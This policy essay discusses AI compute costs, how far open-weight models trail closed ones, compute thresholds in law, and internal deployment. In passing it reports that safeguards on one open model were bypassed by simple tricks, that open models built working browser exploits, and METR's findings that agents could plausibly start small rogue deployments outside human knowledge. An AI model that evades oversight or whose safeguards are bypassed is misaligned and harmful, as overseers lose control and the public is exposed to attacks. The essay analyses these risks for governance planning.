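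Broadcom's backing made borrowing cheaper. The largest group of protected lenders accepted 5.75% interest, while lenders without that protection, who also get repaid last, wanted 8.5%. The deal is good evidence that a developer doesn't need to have the cash itself, but weaker evidence that this holds for much larger sums. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of capacity through 2028. At the price of the first deal, which paid for a little over one gigawatt of chips, that could require up to about $690 billion of debt, and suppliers might not be able to guarantee most of it.

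The Information has described capital as the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. It also cites a total investment of nearly $7 trillion if demand reaches the 156 gigawatts that McKinsey projects for 2030. Epoch AI's answer covers only the near term, so both answers could be right. Spending depends on revenue growth, and lenders are relying on that growth too, so disappointing sales would tighten both limits at once.

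The third limit is how fast the industry can make chips and build data centers. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The leading developers have grown faster by taking a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute, and the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. If those five had 45% and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it in less than two years and could then grow only as fast as the total. This limit alone therefore makes a slowdown likely before the end of the decade, though growth of 2.5-fold a year would still be very fast.

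The largest training runs could keep getting bigger for a while after growth in total spending slowed. A developer that uses a tenth of its research compute for final runs could make them five times as large by raising that share to half. But this would cut the compute left for experiments by almost half, and the developer would risk using the larger runs on a worse training method than it would otherwise have found.

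If spending on final training runs stopped growing, cheaper computation would still let the compute used in them grow about 1.5-fold a year. With methods improving 2.8-fold a year, the best models would gain the equivalent of 4.2 times as much training compute each year. When notable models' training compute grows at its long-run rate of 4.3-fold a year, the equivalent gain is about 12-fold, so progress would slow to a little under 60% of its current pace on a logarithmic scale. The real slowdown would probably be greater, because part of the measured progress in methods came from using them in ever larger models. Followers would still benefit from cheaper chips and published methods, so the gap between them and the leaders would probably narrow.

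## Planning for dangerous capabilities that become cheap

A dangerous capability will probably first appear in a model that only a few companies can afford to train. Those companies can screen customers, block harmful requests and close accounts, and a government has few firms to supervise. If the cost of an equally capable model then falls, other developers will build one, and some may publish it with weak safeguards or none. Restricting the first model provides time to prepare, and planners need to know how much.

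Governments have lost control of a technology this way before. The United States tightly controlled cryptography while strong encryption needed expensive machines. Researchers published better methods in the late 1970s, and by the 1990s home computers could run them, which made US export controls very hard to enforce. Most people benefited, because encryption mainly protects its users. Losing control of a technology that favours attackers would do far more damage.

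### Wider access and stronger leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. They write the relationship as:

performance = f(g(investment))

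Over time, a dollar buys more computation, and the same amount of computation produces better performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability costs $1 billion at first, and the cost falls fourfold a year. A company with $60 million to spend can train such a model after about two years, and a group with $1 million can after five. By then, a leading developer still spending $1 billion gets the equivalent of 1,000 times its original computation. It will probably have found several newer dangerous capabilities, and it can use its better model to defend against the older one.

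That defence has limits. If a task has a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful, the leader's advantage on it shrinks as others catch up. In some fields, attacking is easier than defending, however capable the defender's model is. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still can't easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. They also assume in their basic model that developers have access only to the AI models they train themselves. A published or stolen model gives everyone else the capability at once, without the cost of training.

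### How long the price takes to fall

Training determines who can build a model, but an attacker with a published model pays only to run it. The wait until an attack becomes affordable is:

years = log(starting price ÷ affordable price) ÷ log(yearly fall)

The table applies this to a task that costs $10,000 when a model first manages it, using the rates for fixed-performance cost discussed earlier.

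| How the price falls | Below $1,000 | Below $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold over two years | 7 months | 16 months |
| 13-fold a year | 11 months | 1.8 years |
| 4.7-fold a year | 18 months | 3 years |
| 40% a year | 4.5 years | 9 years |

The last row is the least useful here because it tracks the whole market, while an attacker needs only the cheapest model that works. The first row fits a new capability best, if rival developers catch up as quickly as they have on ordinary tasks.

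Lowering the price of a break-in mainly increases the number of attacks. Many criminal groups could pay $10,000 for one today, but they would choose their targets carefully. At $100 each, they could make 100 attempts for the same money, and small businesses would become worth attacking, as long as the groups could get enough chips to run that many attacks.

A group that can already pay still needs a capable model that will do the task. Closed models refuse many harmful requests, and their developers can ban users. With an open-weight model, the user controls the software and can remove the safeguards. The first useful deadline for defenders is therefore the day an open-weight model can do the task, which may come long before the price falls to $100.

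### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure the lag by counting the months between a new open-weight model and the first closed model that matched its score. Using its general capability index, Epoch AI put the average at four months for the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) made a similar comparison with an index from Artificial Analysis. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test hacking ability in more detail.

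AISI's July estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, called cyber ranges. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) used three new ranges. CAISI matched the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with American models on general and hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index built from hacking tests.

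| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | The leaders since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
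| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, long attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

These estimates agree fairly well, putting open-weight models two to seven months behind closed ones. The lag in hacking isn't consistently longer or shorter than the general lag. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so closed models' lead in hacking narrowed and has since roughly held.

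The lag is shortest on release day and grows until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind that day. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would give them more warning than the public record suggests.

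A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in capability. One of AISI's ranges is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3 came out a few weeks later and was then the best open-weight model at hacking. It reached step 17, according to the US standards agency NIST, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro could match a leading closed model from June on AISI's newer ranges, though neither finished the hardest one.

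### Why dangerous tasks may follow a different path

AISI also recorded what the models cost to run. On short hacking tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. That is a 2.5-fold fall, or about 15-fold a year, which is close to the average for ordinary benchmarks. In a second comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, a 45-fold fall.

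Both comparisons use the developers' advertised prices, and tasks that two models always solve are probably easier than the rest. On the long simulated attack, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was released. An attacker who used V4-Pro to save money would often have failed.

Hacking may get cheaper as fast as ordinary programming because it draws on many of the same skills, which every AI developer is working to improve. Attackers can also tell at once whether a break-in has worked, and one success can pay for many failures. AI help would probably have less effect on the total cost of making a biological weapon, because the attacker would still need a laboratory, materials and months of practical work. A fall in the price of advice from $10,000 to $100 might save only a small part of the budget. The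 harm would come before the price fell, when the advice first became available to people who couldn't get it from an expert.

### What defenders can do with the time

Defenders can use the few months before an open-weight model catches up to repair software that updates itself. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders in April 2026, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

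Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. The Anthropic researchers found that it could also build complete attacks, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64–100% of their tests. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag suggests that GLM-5.3 was somewhat weaker, closer to the frontier models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Either way, defenders had a head start of less than a year.

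If an attack takes 16 months to two years to become cheap enough to use widely, organisations have time to switch on automatic updates, isolate old machines and practise recovering from an attack. In three years, a government could probably pass and enforce a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders, one of the controls Pilz and colleagues suggest for biology. Replacing hospital equipment that nobody can update, or building spare vaccine factories, could take most of the nine years available in the slowest case.

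Defenders can't count on having nine years, so it makes sense to start the work that takes longest before anyone has demonstrated the capability. For this reason, Pilz and colleagues want leading developers to test for dangerous capabilities early and share the results with governments. They also point out that a pause in development works best while few companies can build the model, and more companies become able to build it the longer the pause lasts.

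### Legal thresholds based on training compute

Several governments use the amount of computation in a model's training to decide whether to supervise it. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A US executive order, since revoked, used the same threshold.

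Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop superintelligence development until it can be done safely, propose much lower limits for an international agreement. The table shows what a run of each size would cost on rented H100 chips, using the same assumptions as the GPT-6 Astra estimate above.

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence | Cost of a run that size |
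|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI proposal | 10²² FLOP | Developer must declare the run and get approval | $22,000 |
| MIRI proposal | 10²³ FLOP of post-training | Ban | $220,000 |
| MIRI proposal | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | $2.2 million |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra safety duties | $22 million |
| California law | 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety disclosures and incident reports | $220 million |

A compute threshold is easy to check before anyone has tested the model, and it spares small developers the paperwork. GPT-6 Astra's training run is estimated at more than nine times the highest of these thresholds. But a fixed threshold becomes less effective every year as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given performance falls 2.8-fold a year, a developer can match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with about 10²⁵ FLOP after 2.2 years and about 10²⁴ after 4.5. At the 16-fold rate estimated for developers catching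 up, this would take 10 months and 1.7 years. A worldwide halt would probably slow these improvements, since nobody could try out methods in large training runs, but it wouldn't stop them.

Cheaper chips cause the opposite problem by letting more companies train models above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, including models well behind the frontier. The threshold could then cover dozens of unremarkable models while missing a dangerous one trained efficiently with slightly less compute.

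### Replacing training with inference

A developer can also stay under a threshold by training less and letting the model think for longer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that none of the compute thresholds in Europe, America or Britain placed any duty on inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. This follows roughly from a rule of thumb:

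effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Increasing a model's inference compute ten-thousandfold, or by four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), improves its performance as much as increasing its training compute by 2.8 orders of magnitude. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would then perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP.

The August 2026 analysis by Ruiloba Portilla, a project for MIRI's fellowship, found a similar tradeoff, in which making up for a tenfold cut in training took 14 to 25 times as many tokens. Ord and Ruiloba Portilla disagree about how far a developer can substitute tokens for training. In every half-year of the data, scores stopped rising once models had used a certain number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any token budget. Ruiloba Portilla concluded that thresholds are still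 useful, since a weakly trained model can't reach every level of performance by using more tokens.

The limit may not hold. Ord noted the plateaus and expected developers to raise them, which fits the fact that newer models can use more tokens. The analysis also covers only single attempts, and someone who runs a model many times and keeps the best answer might get further, especially on a task like hacking where success is obvious.

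Counting tokens also overstates the extra computation, because a model trained with less computation is usually smaller. Scaling laws suggest that a model trained with a tenth of the computation would be about a third the size, so each token would take about a third of the computation. The factor of 14 in tokens then becomes less than 5 in computation, and the factor of 25 becomes about 8.

The trade is worthwhile only if the model won't be used too often. Training with 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁵ saves about $20 million at the prices above. If the model trained with more compute costs $1 per task and the other costs $14 to $25, the higher running costs cancel the saving after roughly 0.8 to 1.5 million tasks. A company with millions of customers would lose money by avoiding the threshold this way, but a group that wanted to attack a few hundred targets would save nearly all of the $20 million.

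Ord also sees a benefit in heavy inference. If a model is dangerous only when it thinks at great length, a published or stolen copy is less of a threat, because each user has to pay for the thinking. Evidence from hacking has so far given this hope little support. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 needed only about $1,000 of computation to build an attack on the Firefox browser that could have stolen files and saved passwords from a person who merely loaded a web page.

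### Repairing the thresholds

A regulator could change the threshold over time, but one threshold can't be used both to supervise only the most advanced developers and to catch every model with a certain dangerous capability. The regulator would have to raise it for the first purpose, as those developers train larger models, and lower it for the second, as training becomes more efficient.

Lowering the compute threshold accurately is also difficult. If training methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, a regulator would need a threshold of about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP in three years to keep covering models as capable as today's 10²⁵ FLOP models. If they become 16 times as efficient each year, the threshold would need to be 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a training run of that size costs about $5,500 today. A threshold that low would require regulators to supervise universities and hobbyists, nearly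 all of them harmless, and setting it would still depend on a guess about the rate of progress.

Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. The rule might cover any model above 10²⁶ FLOP, plus reasoning models above 10²⁴. This would close part of the inference loophole, but Ord admits that it would make the rule more complicated and its boundaries less clear. As of 2026, almost every leading model reasons at length, so the lower threshold would apply to most of them.

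Company-level rules avoid some of these calculations. California places its heaviest duties on developers that have both a model over the compute threshold and more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A law could drop the compute test and cover everything a large developer does, including models it never releases and inference it runs itself. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A small developer that gives away a highly capable model could fall outside the rule, and capabilities are most likely to spread through such developers.

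Capability tests directly measure what a model can do, so they work however the developer trained it. They are slower and more expensive than counting FLOP, and their results depend on how much inference the tester pays for. They also come too late to prevent a dangerous training run. Ansari and many of the researchers Ansari reviews would therefore keep compute as a first filter to decide which models need testing.

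Governments could also regulate the companies that sell inference, for example by requiring them to identify large customers and record use. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor or restrict inference and found that commercial providers already had the basic technology for 15. None was adequate against a well-resourced state running its own models, and someone who downloads a model can remove controls built into it. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a home computer matched frontier performance within a year. That comparison used benchmarks, which tend to overstate what small models can do, but it suggests that rules for cloud companies would miss a growing amount of use.

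Existing checks also concentrate on closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models with hacking ability leaves out open-weight ones.

### Slowing the followers down

American officials have tried to lengthen the lag by limiting what Chinese developers can learn from American models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The practice is common and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique.

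The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that the US government sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one reason among several. If the official is right, blocking distillation could give defenders months more to prepare.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was weak at hacking. This is plausible, since a developer can copy only what the stronger model shows in its answers, and American models refuse many hacking requests. But Kimi K3's successor caught up with a June model by November, so Moonshot either found another way to teach hacking skills or got the answers anyway. Blocking distillation may also mean that honest customers face more identity checks and see less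 of the model's reasoning.

The other way to put pressure on developers is to restrict their access to chips. Chinese developers have been able to rent advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. Since November 19, an American rule has required licences for the chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely.

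Suppose an open-weight developer is two months behind the frontier on the day of each release and publishes a major model every six months. Its lag grows to eight months before the next release and averages five. If it released one every 12 months instead, the lag would grow to 14 months and average eight. Defenders would gain three months on average, or more if the developer was also further behind on release day. The gain would last only until Chinese companies had enough chips of their own, and it would not affect open-weight models from America.

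### Cheap models in the hands of defenders

Supporters of open-weight models reply that defenders need them too. A hospital or a small software project can't always get into a restricted programme like Anthropic's, and may not want to send its private code to another company. AISI's July study lists private hosting and low cost among the benefits of open-weight models. As prices fall, attackers will pay less too, but a volunteer-run project could check every change to its code for a few dollars, and any flaw it fixes is closed to all attackers.

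Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

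The Firefox experiment supports the critic. Mozilla had published the security fixes before it sent them to users, and GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws. It succeeded with six recent releases, at about $1,000 each. Cheap models can help defenders fix thousands of flaws, but attackers can use each published fix to learn where to look before users receive the update.

That delay matters more as the number of repairs grows. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026), a researcher who has long supported open models, discusses a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people in the industry named "Black October". He treats it as the moment when the hacking risks of AI began to materialise, but also sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. Flaws have to be found before they can be fixed, and the disclosures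 don't show that open-weight models were to blame.

Cheap models are therefore likely to help defenders most where one organisation can fix its software and update every user within days. They help much less where the owner of a vulnerable machine has to replace it, or where, as with some biological threats, a good defence may not exist. Browser makers such as Mozilla could remove much of the attackers' advantage by withholding the details of a fix until users have it, though open-source projects would have to do some of their work in private.

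## Planning for a frontier that few can afford to run

Even if every capability eventually becomes cheap, the newest may cost so much to run at first that few can afford to use it. High running costs would limit how much work a new model could do at once and make a stolen copy less useful. They would also mean that only the developers, a few governments and some rich companies could use the strongest AI.

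In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) predicted what would happen if pre-training stalled near the level of GPT-5 and most further gains came from longer reasoning. That premise has partly failed, since OpenAI's pre-training began improving quickly again in 2026. But the argument still applies to any new capability that needs a lot of inference.

### How many copies the chips can run

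When a developer finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run it. Dario Amodei has estimated that they could run "millions" of copies. How much work they could do on the first day depends on how much each task needs:

tasks per day = tokens the chips can produce per day ÷ tokens per task

If each task takes 100 times more inference, the chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. Ord notes that one could also picture the same number of copies working 100 times more slowly, which gives the same daily output.

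In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. Epoch used the company's chips and message counts to calculate that GPT-5 could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces the equivalent of 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. However, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to replace one hour of human work on METR's software tasks. The last row of the table adds a hypothetical model that reasons 100 times as long.

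| Assumption | Tokens to replace one working day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| One model token is worth one human token | 240,000 | 79 million |
| METR's tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR's tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| The same, with 100 times the reasoning | 800 million | 24,000 |

Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million AI workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks GPT-5 could do, so they couldn't have replaced 7 million employees.

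Ord says a model that reasons for longer could do 1% as many tasks as an equally capable model that gets its ability from pre-training. This overstates the difference on a fixed number of chips. Ord's rule of thumb is that 100 times the inference computation improves capability about as much as 25 times the training computation. A model trained with 25 times the computation would normally have about five times as many parameters, so it would need about five times as much computation to generate each token. The model that reasons for longer could therefore do about 5% as many tasks. But training the larger model in the same time would take 25 times as many chips, and its developer could then use them all to run it. In that case, the model that reasons for longer could do about 0.2% as many tasks.

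### A smaller jump in AI labour

Some safety researchers worry that a developer could go from no human-level AI workers to millions of them almost overnight. These workers could outmanoeuvre people through speed and numbers even if no single copy were smarter than a person. If each copy cost much less than a human wage, the developer could spend the profits on chips to run more copies.

Ord predicted that heavy inference would soften this jump, and that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they replaced. Governments and safety researchers could then study the systems before they changed the economy. This looked likely when o3 cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. But later evidence suggests that computation costs a few percent of the human wage for software tasks of up to several hours, though Ord's reading of the costs is less favourable.

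High running costs offer less protection against AI that automates AI research, because automating research takes far fewer digital workers than replacing much of the economy. Epoch AI estimated that the frontier developers had around 10,000 staff combined, not all of them researchers. If each of the 7 million digital workers needed 100 times as much inference, the same compute could still run 70,000 of them.

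AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6% of its computing power. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, that share would support 10,000 copies, which would still do as much thinking as 500,000 people. The company could give them more than 6%. But research agents need chips for experiments as well as for thinking, so more agents would mean fewer experiments per agent. This limit on experiments may slow automated research more than the cost of running the agents does.

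### What a thief gains

A thief who copies a model's parameters avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model. Ord gives an approximate formula for the computation a model uses over its lifetime:

total = N × D + post-training + d × N × I

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of times people use the model, and I the number of tokens per use. Ord's rough figures for a model like GPT-4 are a trillion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per use. At those values, running the model costs more in total than pre-training it after 10 billion uses, or after 100 million if each use takes 100 times as many tokens.

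A company selling a stolen model to the public could soon pass 100 million uses, after which theft would save it less than half of the total computation for training and running the model. Someone who wanted only 1,000 answers would save almost all of it, because pre-training took 100,000 times as much computation as those answers would, even at the higher token count. High inference computation therefore deters a commercial rival much more than an attacker with a few valuable targets. Ord accepts this and adds that such an attacker could choose from more models, since longer reasoning could bring weaker ones up to the necessary level.

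The cost also deters poor groups more than governments, which may have their own data centers. A model that relies on long reasoning instead of size is a smaller file, which makes it easier to steal. One proposed defense is to limit how much data can leave a data center. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy a one-terabyte model but only 20 days to copy a 200-gigabyte one.

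Ord expected expensive inference to make open-weight models less dangerous too, but the browser attack built with GLM-5.3 was cheap enough to cast doubt on that.

### Buying a mathematical proof

OpenAI's September 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows what a developer can do with its own model and a lot of chips. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not settled whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

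On September 1, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). Nearly 100 agents solved a problem related to Navier–Stokes, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result. It used its coding tool, Codex, to share the most useful ideas from each group with the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

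OpenAI hasn't published an exact cost, but its executives told reporters it was in the "millions of dollars" (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, which would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rate (Willison, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). The 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at that rate. These estimates leave out the text the agents read, and OpenAI used an unreleased model that may cost more or less to run than Astra.

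If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, $6.5 million comes to about $7 per agent per hour. That rate is low, but the project was expensive because of its size. More than half of the tokens went to other problems, and a buyer who didn't know in advance which problem would be solved would have to pay for those attempts too. Few universities could spend that much on a week of mathematics, though many large companies could.

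Access was a barrier as well as cost. At the same rate, the earlier result on fluids without viscosity would have cost about $37,000. Many mathematics departments could raise that much, but they couldn't have used the model because OpenAI wasn't selling access to it.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on closely related problems, using commercial models that included OpenAI's. OpenAI started its project after hearing rumours that turned out to be about their work. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before the pair published it. Even so, the case shows that a developer can use a better model and far more computation to compete with its own customers. Willison suggests that a rumour of an unpublished solution may now be enough to make someone spend millions to solve the problem first.

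### Use inside the company

OpenAI had been training the model for only four days when it started using the agents. Other developers also use new models before releasing them. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, estimates that in early 2026 the models known only to the leading companies' staff were about two months ahead of the public ones.

The real gap may be wider than two months, since a developer can also give its own model far more inference than most customers would pay for. It may even prefer to keep an expensive model to itself. If only a few customers can afford the model, the developer may earn more by using it to speed up its own research than by selling access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos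 Preview.

Laws give outsiders only a limited view of this work. California requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries. The EU's code of practice asks them to describe how they use a model to develop other AI. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what developers must disclose. Ord says the EU's oversight applies only once a company puts a model on the European market, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the law's coverage of internal use as an open question.

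In the most detailed outside check so far, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their best internal models, including the models' full written reasoning. METR's resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of them runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones, but couldn't make them very hard to stop.

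Expensive inference may make rogue agents easier to notice, because each one would use more chips. But METR expects agents to get better at surviving countermeasures, and a company running thousands of legitimate agents could miss a few extra ones. The review's guarantees were also weak, because any company could have dropped out without the public knowing, and the companies could remove non-public information about themselves.

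### Who holds the computing power

If the best results take a lot of inference, whoever controls the chips decides who gets those results. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and kept growing a third faster than the world total, their combined share would reach about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five.

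Ord predicted that higher running costs might leave more room for smaller companies, because a company can spread the cost of training over many customers but not the cost of inference. The trend in 2026 was the opposite, as OpenAI and Anthropic used their fast-growing revenue to secure more chips. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for data-center capacity built by a rival developer, xAI, including all of its Colossus 1 site. These deals also count against Ord's prediction that inference would reduce the need for giant data centers, although developers still need large sites for training.

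Concentration is a political problem as well as a commercial one. A government or company usually needs many people to carry out a plan, and some of them may refuse or report it. A small group that controlled thousands of obedient AI workers would need fewer people. High running costs reduce the total number of such workers, but give the organisations with the most chips a larger share of them.

In *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, Leicht adds two dangers. A country can download an open-weight model but can't run it at full effort without enough chips, and it can't stockpile inference for an emergency. Governments may also find it easier to monitor AI use while the best models run in only a few data centers. That would help them prevent misuse for a while, but Leicht expects them to be slow to give up their surveillance powers once computation gets cheaper.

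### When the answers become training data

The reassurance so far depends on developers paying the high cost of inference at every use. The training loop described earlier, in which developers train a cheaper model on an expensive model's answers, would let them avoid this. Suppose a model needs $100 of reasoning to solve a certain kind of problem. Solving a million such problems for customers costs $100 million, and the next million costs the same. If the developer instead spends that $100 million generating a million worked solutions, it may be able to train a model on them that solves similar problems for $1 each. The same chips can then do 100 times as many tasks, and outsiders may not learn of the new model until it is finished.

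The developer can then give the new model more time to reason and repeat the process. Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built to play the board game Go:

1. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning.
2. A search program consulted the network thousands of times to look ahead, so together they played better than the network alone.
3. Two copies of this stronger player played 25,000 games against each other.
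4. DeepMind trained the network to predict the stronger player's moves and the results of the games, then started again with the improved network.

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, its rating was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network had a rating of 3,055. Training had therefore produced a network that could play at a professional level with little compute, but the strongest play still needed search, which took much more.

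This is harder to do with language models. A game of Go has a clear winner, and a computer can check many proofs and programs, but nobody can reliably grade a business strategy or a political argument. Errors that slip past the checks end up in the next model's training. Ord also warned that the gains might level off early or require ever larger models. As of October 2025, he had seen no developer succeed with repeated rounds of the process.

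Public accounts can't show whether one has succeeded since. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and half for research and training. The second half would include any inference used to make training data, which OpenAI doesn't report separately. Anthropic's plans suggest that developers see great value in letting AI improve AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes "closing the loop" in its share filing as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails. Closing the loop covers much more than making training data, but the plan makes it unlikely that companies will use their best models mainly to serve customers.

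### Whether the expensive phase lasts long enough

One objection is that costs fall before anyone can benefit from the delay. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. If that growth continued and better methods cut the computation needed for a given task to a third each year, a developer could run 12 times as many copies of a model each year as the year before. A developer that could run only a tenth of the copies it needed would have enough in 11 months, or in less than two years if it could run only a hundredth. Successfully training a new model on the expensive model's answers could end the shortage sooner.

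The objection is right that nobody should rely on high running costs as a lasting barrier. But even a few months of high costs are useful if people have prepared for them, as the early release of Mythos Preview to selected defenders showed. In a year, a regulator can learn what a new system can do and write reporting rules, though a year is too short to build a large public data center. Newer capabilities will probably be expensive to run at first too, so institutions that can use one such period well will be able to use the next.

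The objection also applies more to outsiders than to a well-funded developer. Outsiders have to wait for prices to fall, but the developer can use the capability from the first day. The developer's advantage over everyone else is largest during the months when few people can misuse the capability.

### What planners should do differently

Regulators should start with developers' internal use of AI rather than wait for a product launch. Charnock and colleagues want companies to report the monthly average share of their internal inference that goes to models doing sensitive work such as AI research. They also suggest reporting how long agents work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Regulators should also ask how much inference is used to produce training data, because an increase could be an early sign that an expensive capability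 is about to become cheap.

Publishing all this could reveal trade secrets, and news that one company had moved its chips to research could push rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that companies publish summaries and give the details privately to regulators or auditors. This reporting should be compulsory, unlike METR's review, because companies with something to hide are the most likely to drop out of a voluntary scheme.

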